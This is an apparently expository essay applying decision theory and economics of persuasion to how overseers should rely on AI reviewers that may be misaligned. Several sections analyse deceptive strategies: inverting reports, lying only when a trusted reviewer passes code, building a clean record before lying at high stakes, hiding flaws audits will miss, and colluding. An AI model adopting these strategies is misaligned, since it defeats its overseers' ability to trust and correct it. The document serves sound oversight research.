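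A guarantee of 0 is too pessimistic for T and S if α describes S as a system and is independent of which code T misjudges. An honest S rarely errs, so it can rarely make the same mistake as T. If the overseer ships only after two clean reports, a misaligned S can do no better than invert its reports, even if it sees T's report first. The rule then yields between 0.10 and 0.15 at α = 0.75, whatever the correlation between what T and S observe.

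S is dangerous when its lies depend on T's report. Suppose tests show that S is right in 72.5% of reviews, and the overseer treats its errors as independent of T's. But S makes all of them when T has reported "clean", which is the only time S can affect the decision. Two clean reports then occur for 42.5% of safe code and 27.5% of flawed code, and shipping on them yields 0.5 × (0.425 − 3 × 0.275) = −0.20. The overseer can't detect this from S's overall accuracy alone, and also needs to know how often S is right among the reviews that T passes.

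### How strongly AI models' errors coincide

Experiments on AI models have mostly measured honest mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models from five families judge the same true or false claims. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

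p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two reviewers are each as good as T and their verdicts have the same correlation ρ in both states, they both miss a flaw with probability 0.09 + 0.21ρ and both pass safe code with probability 0.49 + 0.21ρ. In the original decision, the pair is worth 0.11 − 0.21ρ, which falls to zero when ρ reaches about 0.52.

Gorbett and colleagues found correlations large enough to matter. For simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, the average correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. In the shipping example, these correspond to 0.03 and 0.06, compared with 0.11 for independent errors. The models' written answers had an average correlation of 0.25, adjusted for how often they answered yes.

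Choosing models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors in the experiment. With one type of classifier, two models from the same family accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for models from different families. With another type, the rate was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, and accuracy accounted for about half of the shared error. In the shipping example, too, improving accuracy helps more than reducing correlation. Raising both reviewers' accuracy from 70% to 75% at a correlation of 0.36 makes the pair worth 0.12, while lowering the correlation to 0.26 and keeping accuracy at 70% makes it worth 0.06.

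Studies of other tasks report higher correlations. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different small models making rough numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.59. Thirty such estimates carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones, and adding more models would never raise this above 1.7. For forecasts on 568 questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of the 0.77 may come from the questions, since an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster err in the same direction.

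Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) has similar results for GPT-4.1 and two Claude models on difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and either Claude model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 70% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance, but each comparison used only 14 or 15 questions.

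These results make independent errors a bad default assumption for two AI reviewers, even if both are honest. The correlation between their errors varies too much across tasks for an overseer to apply an estimate from one task to another. None of the experiments measured deliberate deception, so they don't establish how often a misaligned S could predict and exploit T's mistakes.

### Reports of unknown origin

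Sometimes the overseer receives a report without knowing which source produced it, for example when an AI system summarises several reviews and leaves out the names. Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, show that the overseer's experiment is then the average of the sources' tables, weighted by how often each source is used. An experiment that also reveals the source always dominates this average, because the overseer can ignore the name.

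Suppose half of all reports come from T and half from an honest S. If the overseer can't tell which source sent a report, it is right 82.5% of the time and is worth 0.15 in the original decision. When each report is labeled with its source, the overseer ignores T and follows S, which is worth 0.20 on average.

An overseer who doesn't know which source sent each report can make up for this with more reports, as long as no source misleads on average. Immorlica and colleagues bound how many are needed when there are two states and two possible reports. If the average report is right 75% of the time in either state, then in large samples an overseer who doesn't know the sources needs at most about five times as many reports to do as well as one who does. If the average report is right only 51% of the time, the overseer needs at most about a hundred times as many.

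That bound excludes sources that invert the truth, and a source of unknown alignment may do so. The worst-case S is a mixture of a truthful reviewer and an inverting one, whose tables partly cancel when averaged. At α = 0.75, S alone guarantees nothing in the original decision. An overseer who could tell which reviewer was reporting would follow the truthful one and ignore the other, which would guarantee 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30. Finding out whether S is aligned is therefore worth more in this case than adding T.

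Asking S again doesn't solve the problem. Immorlica and colleagues assume that each report comes from a freshly drawn source, but S is either aligned in all its reviews or misaligned in all of them. If a misaligned S inverts every report, no number of clean reports from S can make the overseer more than 75% sure of safety at α = 0.75. One clean report from each of two different reviewers, each as good as S and independently aligned with probability 0.75, would raise the overseer's confidence to 87%.

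### When sources have more than two reports

With more than two possible reports, an untrusted source may have no single strategy that is worst for every decision, in which case the overseer can't reduce it to one worst-case table. For example, suppose QuantEcon's three-report source is truthful with probability 0.9. When truthful, it sends "clean", "no opinion" and "warning" with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for safe code, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for flawed code.

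In the original decision, the overseer should ship only after "clean". To limit the overseer to the guarantee of 0.02, a misaligned source has to report "clean" whenever it has no opinion, because shipping code it has no opinion on loses money on average. If the stakes are reversed, so that shipping safe code gains 3 and shipping flawed code loses 1, the overseer should hold only after "warning", and a misaligned source with no opinion has to report "warning" instead. It can't follow both strategies, so neither strategy's table always dominates the other's.

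The overseer then has to compare guarantees for each decision separately. If the three-report source is certain to be honest, it dominates T. At α = 0.87 the comparison depends on the loss from shipping flawed code:

| Loss from shipping flawed code | T | Guarantee from the three-report source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.185 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

T is the better choice when the loss is 1, and the three-report source is better when the loss is 2. When the loss is 3, neither is worth consulting alone. An overseer who expects to face several such decisions can add up a source's guarantees, weighted by how often each decision arises. This total may understate the source's overall guarantee, because a misaligned source that must use one strategy throughout can't choose the most harmful strategy for each decision.

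## Sources with aims of their own

A guarantee is based on the worst an untrusted source could do, but most advisers are neither that hostile nor fully honest. A salesman, for example, wants customers to like what they buy, but also wants them to buy more. Such a source chooses its reports with the overseer's response in mind, and the overseer responds with the source's aims in mind, so the source's table of report probabilities is not fixed in advance. It is the result of an *equilibrium*, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Two AIs that know the same things can therefore have very different tables if their aims differ, so ranking sources by what they know can mislead.

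### When talk is free

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk. A sender knows a fact and a receiver acts on the sender's message, but the message itself does not affect either party's payoff. Suppose an overseer must decide how much computing time to grant an AI for a task, on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI knows the right amount θ, and the overseer considers all values equally likely. If the overseer grants a, the overseer loses (a − θ)² and the AI loses (a − θ − 0.1)². The AI therefore always wants 0.1 more than the right amount, and the overseer knows this.

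Exact reports can't survive here. If the overseer granted whatever the AI asked for, the AI would ask for θ + 0.1. If the overseer then subtracted 0.1 from every request, the AI would add 0.2, and so on without end. A vaguer message can survive. Suppose the AI reports only "little" or "much", with the dividing line at x. The overseer grants the midpoint of the range, x/2 after "little" and (1 + x)/2 after "much". At θ = x the AI must be indifferent between the two grants, so its preferred amount must lie halfway between them:

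x + 0.1 = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = 0.3.

The same condition makes each range 0.4 longer than the one below it. Three ranges would have a total length above 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale has length 1, so the AI can credibly send at most two messages. A range of length ℓ adds ℓ³/12 to the overseer's expected loss. With two ranges, of lengths 0.3 and 0.7, the expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

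A trusted source that can only tell whether θ is in the upper or the lower half, and reports it honestly, gives an expected loss of (0.5³ + 0.5³)/12, or about 0.021. This source knows far less than the AI but leaves the overseer better off. The overseer would also be better off if the AI itself could see only which half θ was in, because it would then have no reason to lie about it.

How much the AI can convey depends on the size of its bias:

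| AI's bias | Most messages it can credibly send | Overseer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

In the last row the AI conveys nothing. The trusted source that reports only halves is better than the AI once the bias exceeds about 0.066. These losses are the best case for the overseer, because there is always another equilibrium in which the overseer ignores the AI and the AI has no reason to be informative. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, equilibria always take this form of ranges. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repaired mistakes in one proof and confirmed the theorem.

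The model best fits an AI that adjusts to the overseer's discounting, since that adjustment causes the loss of 0.031. If an AI instead exaggerates every request by 0.1, the overseer can subtract 0.1 and lose nothing, just as an overseer can reverse an inverted report. An AI with fixed weights might adjust by reasoning about how the overseer will respond. Its developer might also unintentionally train the next version to adjust, by using data on which requests users granted.

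An expert's knowledge can also depend on how others will use it. Deimen and Szalay (2017) study an expert who chooses what to learn. If the expert will make the decision, it learns which action it prefers. If it can only advise, the listener discounts advice based on that information, so in some problems the expert instead learns things that are equally useful to both of them.

### The same AI under different rules

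In the original shipping decision, cheap talk from an AI that wants all code shipped is worth nothing, because if any message led the overseer to ship, the AI would send that message about all code.

Rules about evidence can change this completely. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts cheap talk with models of *verifiable disclosure*, in which a source can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose the AI can prove that code is safe whenever it is, and the overseer knows this. The AI then always proves it, because it wants the code shipped. When no proof arrives, the overseer concludes that the code is flawed and holds it. The AI is now worth 0.5, as much as a perfect reviewer, although its knowledge and aims are unchanged. Kartik's own model falls between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. The source can lie, but the penalty grows as the lie gets further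 from the truth.

### When the source can commit to a reporting rule

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the sender chooses a reporting rule in advance, and the receiver knows the rule and that the sender will follow it. Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. Only 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then guilty with probability exactly 1/2, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that only 30% are guilty.

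An AI that wants all code shipped can do the same to the overseer. It recommends shipping for all safe code and for a share f of flawed code, and it makes f as large as the overseer will tolerate. A recommendation must leave the overseer 75% sure of safety, so

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5f) = 0.75, which gives f = 1/3.

The overseer ships two-thirds of all code and gets 0.5 × (1 − 3 × 1/3) = 0, the same as with no source. Commitment helps only the AI, which could get no code shipped through cheap talk. The AI's value to the overseer is 0 in every ship-or-hold decision, because the AI always pushes until the overseer is only just willing to follow its recommendation. Any trusted source with positive value, however weak, is therefore better than this AI.

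Blackwell's test would give the opposite answer. Someone who observed the AI in this decision would see it pass all safe code and a third of flawed code. Its posteriors, 0 and 0.75, lie outside the 0.30 and 0.70 of T, the trusted reviewer that is right 70% of the time, so the AI's table dominates T's. Suppose the loss from shipping flawed code then falls from 3 to 2. The AI would be worth 0.17 with its earlier table, compared with 0.05 for T. But the AI's table changes with the decision. The overseer now needs to be only 67% sure that code is safe before shipping it, so the AI passes half of the flawed code and is worth 0. An overseer who relied on the test would therefore have picked the worse source.

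The smaller loss also brought the overseer's preferences closer to the AI's, and the AI revealed less. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that this can happen when a sender can commit. In Crawford and Sobel's model, by contrast, the receiver does better as preferences become more similar, if both sides settle on the equilibrium with the most ranges.

The overseer can do somewhat better when one message has to cover many related questions. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, consider n yes-or-no facts. The overseer gets 1 for each fact guessed correctly, and the AI wants as many guesses of "yes" as possible. If the facts are independent, the overseer does no better than by guessing from the prior, even when the AI uses whichever of its optimal rules is best for the overseer. If the facts are related, the overseer can gain, but by at most 50% of the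 payoff from guessing from the prior. In an example with six related facts, the gain is about 26%.

The proof of the upper limit uses a simple reporting strategy. The AI draws a fake set of answers from the prior and sends it with the true set, without revealing which is which. The receiver guesses "yes" wherever either set contains a "yes". This guarantees the AI a certain number of "yes" guesses, and its best rule must do at least as well, which limits how many guesses the receiver can get right.

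Whether an AI can commit in this sense is debatable. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, argue that deploying a model with fixed weights commits it, since the weights determine how it responds to any conversation. They add that cheap talk may become the better model as AI agents retain more information between sessions. Even with fixed weights, the theory also requires the overseer to know the reporting rule. The overseer can usually only estimate this rule from past reports, which may come from decisions with different stakes.

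### When the announced rule may not hold

A source may announce a reporting rule but not always follow it. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study a leader who commissions a central bank report to attract investment. The report follows the announced rule with probability χ, which is called the bank's *credibility*. Otherwise, the leader chooses the message. The firm that reads the report can't tell which has happened.

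The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment earns the firm 1 if the economy is good and −1 if it is bad, a small one earns 3/4 or −1/4, and no investment earns 0. The firm makes a large investment if it is at least 75% sure the economy is good, and none if it is at least 75% sure the economy is bad. Without a report, it makes a small investment and expects to earn 1/4.

With full credibility, the leader commissions a report that is right three-quarters of the time. Good news leads to a large investment and bad news to a small one. The firm still expects a profit of only 1/4, because it is indifferent between two actions after either message. If χ is 2/3, that report no longer works, because the leader would send good news whenever the bank gave in to pressure, and the firm would stop believing it. The leader instead commissions a fully accurate report. Good news now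 arrives in every good economy and, because of the leader's interference, in a third of bad ones. It leaves the firm 75% sure that the economy is good, which is enough for a large investment. After bad news, the firm knows the economy is bad and invests nothing. Its expected profit is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so the firm gains when the bank is less credible.

The benefit arises only when χ is at least 2/3 but below 3/4. The firm's expected profit is 1/4 when χ is at least 3/4. As χ falls from 3/4 to 2/3, the leader has to reveal more bad news to keep good news believable, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. Just below 2/3, even a fully revealing report can't support a large investment, so the leader reveals nothing and the expected profit drops back to 1/4.

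In the original shipping decision, lower credibility never helps the overseer. The AI's advice against shipping already proves that the code is flawed, so that advice cannot become more informative. As χ falls from 1 to 2/3, the announced rule becomes just strict enough to offset the interference, and the AI is still worth 0 to the overseer. Lower credibility could help only if the overseer had a third option, such as releasing the code to a few users first.

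The AI's value also depends on who writes the reporting rule. Suppose the AI complies with the rule with probability χ = 0.9 and otherwise recommends shipping everything. If the overseer can impose a rule of full honesty, the AI recommends shipping only a tenth of flawed code and is worth 0.5 × (1 − 3 × 0.1) = 0.35. If the AI, or a developer who shares its aims, writes the rule, the AI is worth 0, even though the probability of compliance is the same.

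### Honest until the stakes are high

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. Someone with bad motives can gain by being accurate and useful for a while, then exploiting the resulting reputation.

A two-review version of the shipping decision illustrates this. Suppose the AI always judges the code correctly. With probability 0.75 it is a friend, which reports honestly, and otherwise it is an enemy, which wants all code shipped. The second review has ten times the stakes of the first, and the overseer learns whether the first report was true before receiving the second.

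The enemy always recommends shipping in the second review, because no reviews follow it. If the overseer still thinks the AI is 75% likely to be a friend, a recommendation raises the probability that the code is safe to 80%, and the overseer ships. A lie in the first review would expose the enemy and make it lose this larger prize, so it reports the first piece of code truthfully. Friend and enemy then have identical records, and the overseer's estimate should stay at 75%. It should stay there even after a hundred small reviews if the enemy were waiting for the large one.

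The AI is worth 0.5 per unit of stakes in the first review, but only 0.5 × (1 − 3 × 0.25) = 0.125 in the second. In the second review, a trusted reviewer that is right more than about 81% of the time would be better than the AI, even though the AI has complete information and a perfect record.

Suppose the AI is a friend with probability 0.6 and otherwise an enemy. At that probability the overseer wouldn't ship on the AI's word in the large review, so an enemy must first build trust in the small one. If an enemy lied about every flawed piece of code in the small review, a truthful warning would prove that the AI was a friend, and the enemy would do better to send one. If an enemy never lied there, a truthful warning would leave the probability at 0.6. In equilibrium, an enemy reports a flaw truthfully three times in four. A truthful warning then raises the probability of friendship to 0.6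 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 2/3, which leaves the overseer indifferent about shipping on the AI's word in the large review. The AI is worth 0.35 in the small review and nothing in the large one.

An AI can behave like this without memory, because the overseer keeps its track record, and a model with a fixed policy of lying only when the stakes are high will build up a good one. The model must be able to recognise high stakes, and its aims must extend beyond the current conversation. A model that expects its developer to replace it soon has less reason to protect its reputation, unless its successor will have the same aims and inherit the trust.

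The overseer may be able to control the stakes. Atakan et al. (2020) discuss relationships in which one side controls them, such as an investor who decides how much to save before hearing a financial adviser's recommendation. An overseer who releases code to a small group first reduces what a reviewer can gain from a single lie. This works only if the small release would expose the flaw the reviewer lied about, and a flaw that a malicious reviewer deliberately let through might stay hidden until the full release.

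### Several advisers with different biases

Competition may force out information that no single biased source would reveal. In the model of Collina and colleagues, several AI providers each commit to a rule for how their model converses, and the user, who knows all the rules, makes the best use of them. The result depends on an assumption about the AIs' combined preferences. Let u be the user's payoff and Uᵢ that of provider i, on a scale from 0 to 1. There must be nonnegative weights wᵢ that sum to 1, and a constant c, such that

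|Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every action a and state y.

Some weighted average of the AIs' payoffs must come close to the user's, even if no single AI's does. The paper's example is a doctor who consults AIs owned by rival drug companies. Each AI's payoff depends partly on patients getting good treatment and partly on sales of its owner's drugs. Each extra sale by one company takes a sale from another, so the biases cancel out in the average.

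Suppose the user tries out all the AIs and then relies on the best one. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the user gets at least what a perfectly aligned AI would provide, minus 2ε. If the user got less, any provider could get the user to choose its AI by switching to the rule that an aligned AI would follow. In equilibrium no provider gains from this switch. The weighted average of the providers' payoffs is nearly the user's own payoff, so the user can't gain much from the switch either. The user doesn't need to know the weights. A similar result holds for a user who consults all the AIs at once, provided that an aligned AI could tell the user the best action.

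In the shipping decision, suppose one AI has the overseer's payoffs plus 4 whenever code ships, and another has the overseer's payoffs minus 4 whenever code ships. The first gets a higher payoff from shipping even flawed code, and the second gets a higher payoff from holding even safe code. Each is worth 0 to the overseer if it is the only adviser and can commit. Their average payoff equals the overseer's, so ε is 0, and when they compete the overseer gets the full 0.5. Ten AIs that were all biased towards shipping would not protect the overseer in this way, because they could all pass a third of flawed code and none would gain by offering a stricter rule.

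Collina and colleagues tested the assumption on language models. In one test, GPT-4.1-mini scored 1,000 ethical scenarios, using a plain prompt about common sense to represent the user and 100 reworded prompts to represent the misaligned AIs. The best weighted average of the 100 AIs' scores had a squared error about 52% lower than the best single AI's. In a second test, with average human film ratings as the target, the reduction was about 71%. A simple average did worse than the best single AI on the films, so the weights matter. Combinations of nine language models also matched the survey answers of individual Americans better than any single model did.

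These results are encouraging, but they support a weaker condition than the theorem needs. The theorem requires a limit on the largest gap over all actions and states, while the experiments measured the average squared gap, which can be small even if the combination is far off in a few dangerous cases. The AIs in the first two tests were also the same model under different prompts, and they had no reason to mislead anyone.

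A separate simulation computed equilibria for five or six advisers, each represented by a given payoff table. The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical lower bound and was usually above it, and adding a second adviser improved it significantly in most cases. No language models acted as advisers, so the simulation tested the theory's predictions but not how such models compete.

The assumption might also hold because developers all try to match the user's preferences but err in different directions. Collina and colleagues calculate how many AIs this would take if the errors were independent and averaged out to zero. In the shipping decision, where payoffs range from −3 to 1, the overseer would need about 16,000 AIs under their formula to have a 95% chance of coming within 0.1 of an aligned AI's value. The formula is conservative, so fewer may be enough, but no number of AIs would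 average out a bias that all developers train into their models, such as a tendency to flatter.

The theorem also assumes that the AIs act separately. UK AISI warns that AI systems may be better than people at colluding, for instance because they can show each other their code or reasoning. If the weighted average of the AIs' payoffs exactly matches the overseer's payoff, an agreement about a single decision can't make every positively weighted AI better off than full disclosure would. The overseer would then also do better than with full information, which is impossible. AIs that trade favours across many decisions could escape this limit.

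### Aims that come from training

Developers can try to train an AI's bias away, but how much a partial improvement helps depends on the decision. When the overseer chooses an amount, such as computing time, halving the AI's bias from 0.1 to 0.05 roughly halves the loss. When the overseer decides whether to ship code, a developer could remove most of the AI's interest in shipping flawed code without helping the overseer. Suppose the AI gains 1 when safe code ships and x when flawed code ships. If x is even slightly above zero, an AI that can commit to a reporting rule passes a third of flawed code and is worth 0 to the overseer. If x is below zero, the AI does best by reporting truthfully and is worth 0.5.

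Training can create the bias. If a developer gives a model a reward of 1 whenever the overseer accepts its code, and the model comes to aim for acceptance, it will favor shipping all code. Suppose the developer also deducts 3 for every shipped flaw that a later audit finds. If audits find a share d of flaws, the model's expected payoff from shipping flawed code is x = 1 − 3d, which is negative when audits find more than a third of the flaws.

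That calculation treats all flaws as equally easy to find. A model that can predict which flaws an audit will miss faces a different d for each one. It would report the flaws that the audit is likely to catch and recommend shipping code with the others. An overseer who judged the model by audit results would then think it was honest, because the audits that set its reward would also be the evidence about its honesty.

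## Letting the source decide

An overseer can rely on a source to different degrees. An overseer who *consults* the source works out what its report implies and then acts. One who *adopts* its probabilities uses them directly, so if the source puts the chance of safety at 95%, the overseer acts on 95%. One who *hands over* the decision lets the source choose the action, so the source's values matter as well as its beliefs.

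If the overseer knows that a source such as the strong reviewer S reverses every report, consulting it is still worthwhile, but adopting its probabilities leads to heavy losses.

### Total trust

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) ask when someone should be willing to give an expert power of attorney. The expert would decide using its own probabilities but that person's payoffs, so the question is only whether to rely on the expert's beliefs. They propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to have any decision made with the expert's probabilities instead of one's own.

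This condition covers every possible decision, which makes it hard to check directly. They prove that it is equivalent to a condition on estimates, which they call *total trust*. Let E be the overseer's expectation and Ê(X) the source's estimate of a quantity X, which the overseer doesn't yet know. The overseer totally trusts the source if

E[X | Ê(X) ≥ t] ≥ t for every quantity X and every number t.

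If the overseer learns only that the source's estimate is at least t, the overseer's own estimate must also be at least t. The same holds for estimates of at most t, because X can be replaced by −X.

One half of the equivalence is easy to prove. Suppose the condition fails, so that when the source values X at t or more, the overseer expects X to be worth less than t. If the choice is between X and a fixed payment slightly below t, the source takes X exactly when it values X at t or more, and the overseer would have expected more from always taking the payment. The other half is harder because the proof has to rule out a loss in decisions with any number of options.

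An older and stricter principle, *Reflection*, requires the overseer to adopt the source's probabilities exactly on learning them. Dorst and colleagues reject it as a general account of deference because it fails for experts who doubt their own judgment. Suppose the overseer thinks two possible states, a and b, are equally likely. The source is 90% sure of a whenever a is true, and 80% sure of b whenever b is true. An overseer who hears "90% for a" becomes certain of a, which violates Reflection. But the source's probabilities are always closer to the truth than the overseer's initial 50%, so the overseer should still prefer the source's decisions to unaided ones.

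### An overconfident forecaster

A source can also deserve the decision when its numbers are too high. *Local Trust*, a blog post based on the paper, describes a weather forecaster named Alice with this record:

| Alice's forecast of rain | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

It rains on 40% of days overall. Alice is overconfident when she forecasts a 75% chance of rain, but over all the days on which she forecasts 75% or more, it rains exactly 75% of the time, because it rains more often than that on the rare days when she is certain of rain.

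A bet that wins 28 if it rains and loses 72 if it doesn't is worth accepting only if the chance of rain is above 72%. Someone who ignores Alice declines and gets 0. If Alice decides, she accepts when her forecast is 100% or 75%. Accepting gains 28 after the first forecast and loses 2 on average after the second, so her decisions yield 28/15 − 2/3 = 1.2 on average. Someone who consults her and knows her record can correct for her overconfidence by accepting only when she is certain, which yields 1.87. Letting Alice decide is therefore better than ignoring her but worse than consulting her and correcting her forecasts.

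Her record is only just good enough to justify letting her decide. If it rained on only 60% of the days when she gave a 75% chance of rain, letting her decide would yield −2.1, which is worse than ignoring her. Overconfidence is therefore harmless to an overseer who consults the source and knows its record, but it may rule out letting the source decide.

### Trusted on one question only

Alice passes the test for bets on rain, but she would fail it if the bets could also depend on her forecast. If the same bet is void unless she forecasts 75%, she accepts it whenever it applies, and it then loses 2 on average, so declining would be better. A source that is certain of its own probabilities can earn total trust on a single question without satisfying Reflection, as Alice does, but it can earn total trust on every decision only if it satisfies Reflection.

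This restricted, or local, form of trust suits most real experts. Dorst and colleagues conjecture, but do not fully prove, that total trust on one question is enough for every decision that depends only on the answer to that question. This holds for yes-or-no questions, because any such decision can be broken down into bets at different thresholds. A reviewer trusted on whether code is flawed may still be a poor choice to decide whether to ship it, if the payoff also depends on the code's importance and the reviewer is wrong about that.

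Total trust and Blackwell dominance are both conditions that must hold in every decision, but they compare different things. Blackwell dominance compares two sources, assuming the overseer interprets both correctly. Under that assumption, using any source is at least as good as using none. Total trust compares the source's own decisions with those the overseer would make unaided, and many sources do not meet this condition.

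Consulting a source and letting it decide can therefore favor different sources. Suppose honest S is still right 95% of the time but states its confidence as 99%, while the weaker reviewer T is right 70% of the time and states 70%. If shipping clean code gains 1 and shipping flawed code loses 30, shipping makes sense only above about 97% confidence. S would ship the half of the code it judged clean, for an average payoff of 0.5 × (0.95 − 30 × 0.05) = −0.275. T would hold everything and get 0. S dominates T, but the overseer should leave this decision to T. If both sources stated correct posteriors, letting a source decide would give the same result as consulting it, and Blackwell's ranking would apply again.

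A good average score isn't enough to justify letting a source decide either. Dorst and colleagues prove that an overseer totally trusts an estimate if and only if they expect it to be more accurate than their own on every measure that rewards honest estimates, except where the two are certain to coincide. In one of their examples, an expert has a squared error at least as low as the overseer's on every proposition, but when the expert is 90% sure of one particular state, the overseer should be only 80% sure. The expert would then accept a bet on that state that wins 15 or loses 85, and the overseer would lose 5 on average. An overseer who picks an AI by its average forecasting score could make this mistake when the stakes are high and the acceptable risk of error is small.

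### When the source has other values

Power of attorney assumes that the expert pursues the other person's interests. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* extends the theory to agents with values of their own. Its main theorem applies when the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values and the set of possible decisions is rich enough. A person can then be willing to hand over every decision in the set only if the agent shares every strict preference between two actions that the person still has after learning the agent's beliefs and values. Almost any remaining disagreement would affect at least one of the decisions.

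Handing over one particular decision requires much less, though better information is not always enough. In an example from the same paper, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and its owner would open it for an average of 2. An agent learns one of the two amounts that the box doesn't contain. If the agent passed this on truthfully, the owner would average 2.33. But the agent values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than the owner does, with equal probability. If the agent decides, the owner averages 1.92, which is less than 2 because the owner loses slightly more from the misalignment than they gain from the information.

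Handing over the choice can also change which decisions arise. The paper uses *reach* for the set of options available to an agent. In another example, the owner faces one of three boxes at random, and opening only the worthwhile ones yields 0.67 on average. An agent with the same beliefs and values can also access two better boxes, and averages 1.9. The owner should hand over the choice even if the agent charges 1. But greater reach can also make things worse if it includes options more harmful than any the owner has.

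### Delegating without knowing whether the AI is aligned

In both theories, the overseer assigns probabilities to what the source believes and wants. Fudenberg and Liang assume much less in the June 2026 version of their paper. Their designer knows only the success rate in each patient group. The payoffs are the same as the doctor's in the earlier example: 1 for treating a patient who benefits, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for not treating.

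The designer lets the AI decide, subject to two controls. The first fixes the share of each group that the AI treats, but lets the AI choose which patients in the group to treat. The second limits how informative the AI's inputs are by keeping every patient's probability of success, given those inputs, between a lower and an upper bound. The designer might do this by withholding some data or making it coarser. Neither control requires the designer to check the AI's reasoning.

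In the September 2025 version, Fudenberg and Liang had the AI report probabilities for the designer to act on, so a misaligned AI could influence both how many patients received treatment and which ones. When the share of patients treated is fixed, the AI controls only which ones are treated, so letting the AI choose the patients is never worse for the designer than asking it for advice.

In a group with a 50% success rate, treating everyone or no one gives a payoff of 0. If the inputs are unrestricted and the AI treats half the group, the best case is that the data identify exactly who benefits and an aligned AI treats those patients, for a payoff of +0.5. In the worst case, the data are just as informative but a misaligned AI treats the other half, for a payoff of −0.5.

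Now suppose the bounds are 0.3 and 0.7. At most, the data can divide the group into one half with a 70% success rate and another with 30%. Treating the better half yields 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = +0.2, and treating the worse half yields −0.2.

Fudenberg and Liang plot the worst-case payoff against the best-case payoff. Ignoring the AI gives the *distrust point*, which is 0 in both cases here. Treating the share of the group that gives an aligned AI the most scope gives the *reliance point*, which is −0.5 in the worst case and +0.5 in the best with unrestricted inputs. Treating a smaller share gives a point on the straight line between them, such as −0.25 and +0.25 for a quarter of the group. Each extra unit of best-case payoff lowers the worst-case payoff by one unit, so limiting the number of treatments reduces the risk without improving the ratio of possible gain to possible loss.

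Their designer maximises a weighted average of the two cases. On a straight line, one of the endpoints is always among the best choices. With unrestricted inputs, the designer therefore relies on the AI if the weight on the worst case is below one half and ignores it if the weight is above that.

### Why the best input limits are lopsided

Bounds of 0.3 and 0.7 shrink both cases equally, so they don't improve the terms either. Raising only the upper bound does. If the bounds are 0.3 and 1, the data can at most pick out patients who are certain to benefit and leave the rest with a 30% success rate. Let L be the lower bound, H the upper bound and p the group's success rate. The share who can have the highest success probability is

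r = (p − L) / (H − L) = (0.5 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) = 2/7.

The designer has the AI treat this share, with these results:

| Bounds on success probability | Share treated | Best case | Worst case | Best-case gain per unit of worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 1/2 | +0.200 | −0.200 | 1 |
| 0.3 and 1 | 2/7 | +0.286 | −0.114 | 2.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 1/2 | +0.500 | −0.500 | 1 |

Raising the upper bound helps an aligned AI because it can now treat only patients who benefit. It also limits a misaligned AI, because the designer can get this benefit from fewer treatments. Lowering the lower bound can help an aligned AI find more patients who benefit if the data also identify those who don't, but a misaligned AI can use the same data to find the patients most likely to be harmed.

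When the success rate is below 50%, the best design therefore never limits how strongly the data can indicate success. It limits how strongly they can indicate failure only if the designer is cautious enough. When the success rate is above 50%, the limits are reversed. Without the AI, the designer would treat everyone in these groups, so the AI's task is to find the patients to leave out. At exactly 50%, both designs are equally good.

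More caution, meaning more weight on the worst case, makes the limits tighter. In the 50% group, the best lower bound is 0 for weights up to 0.25. It rises to 0.35 at a weight of 0.6, where the AI treats 23% of the group, and to 0.47 at a weight of 0.9, where it treats 5%.

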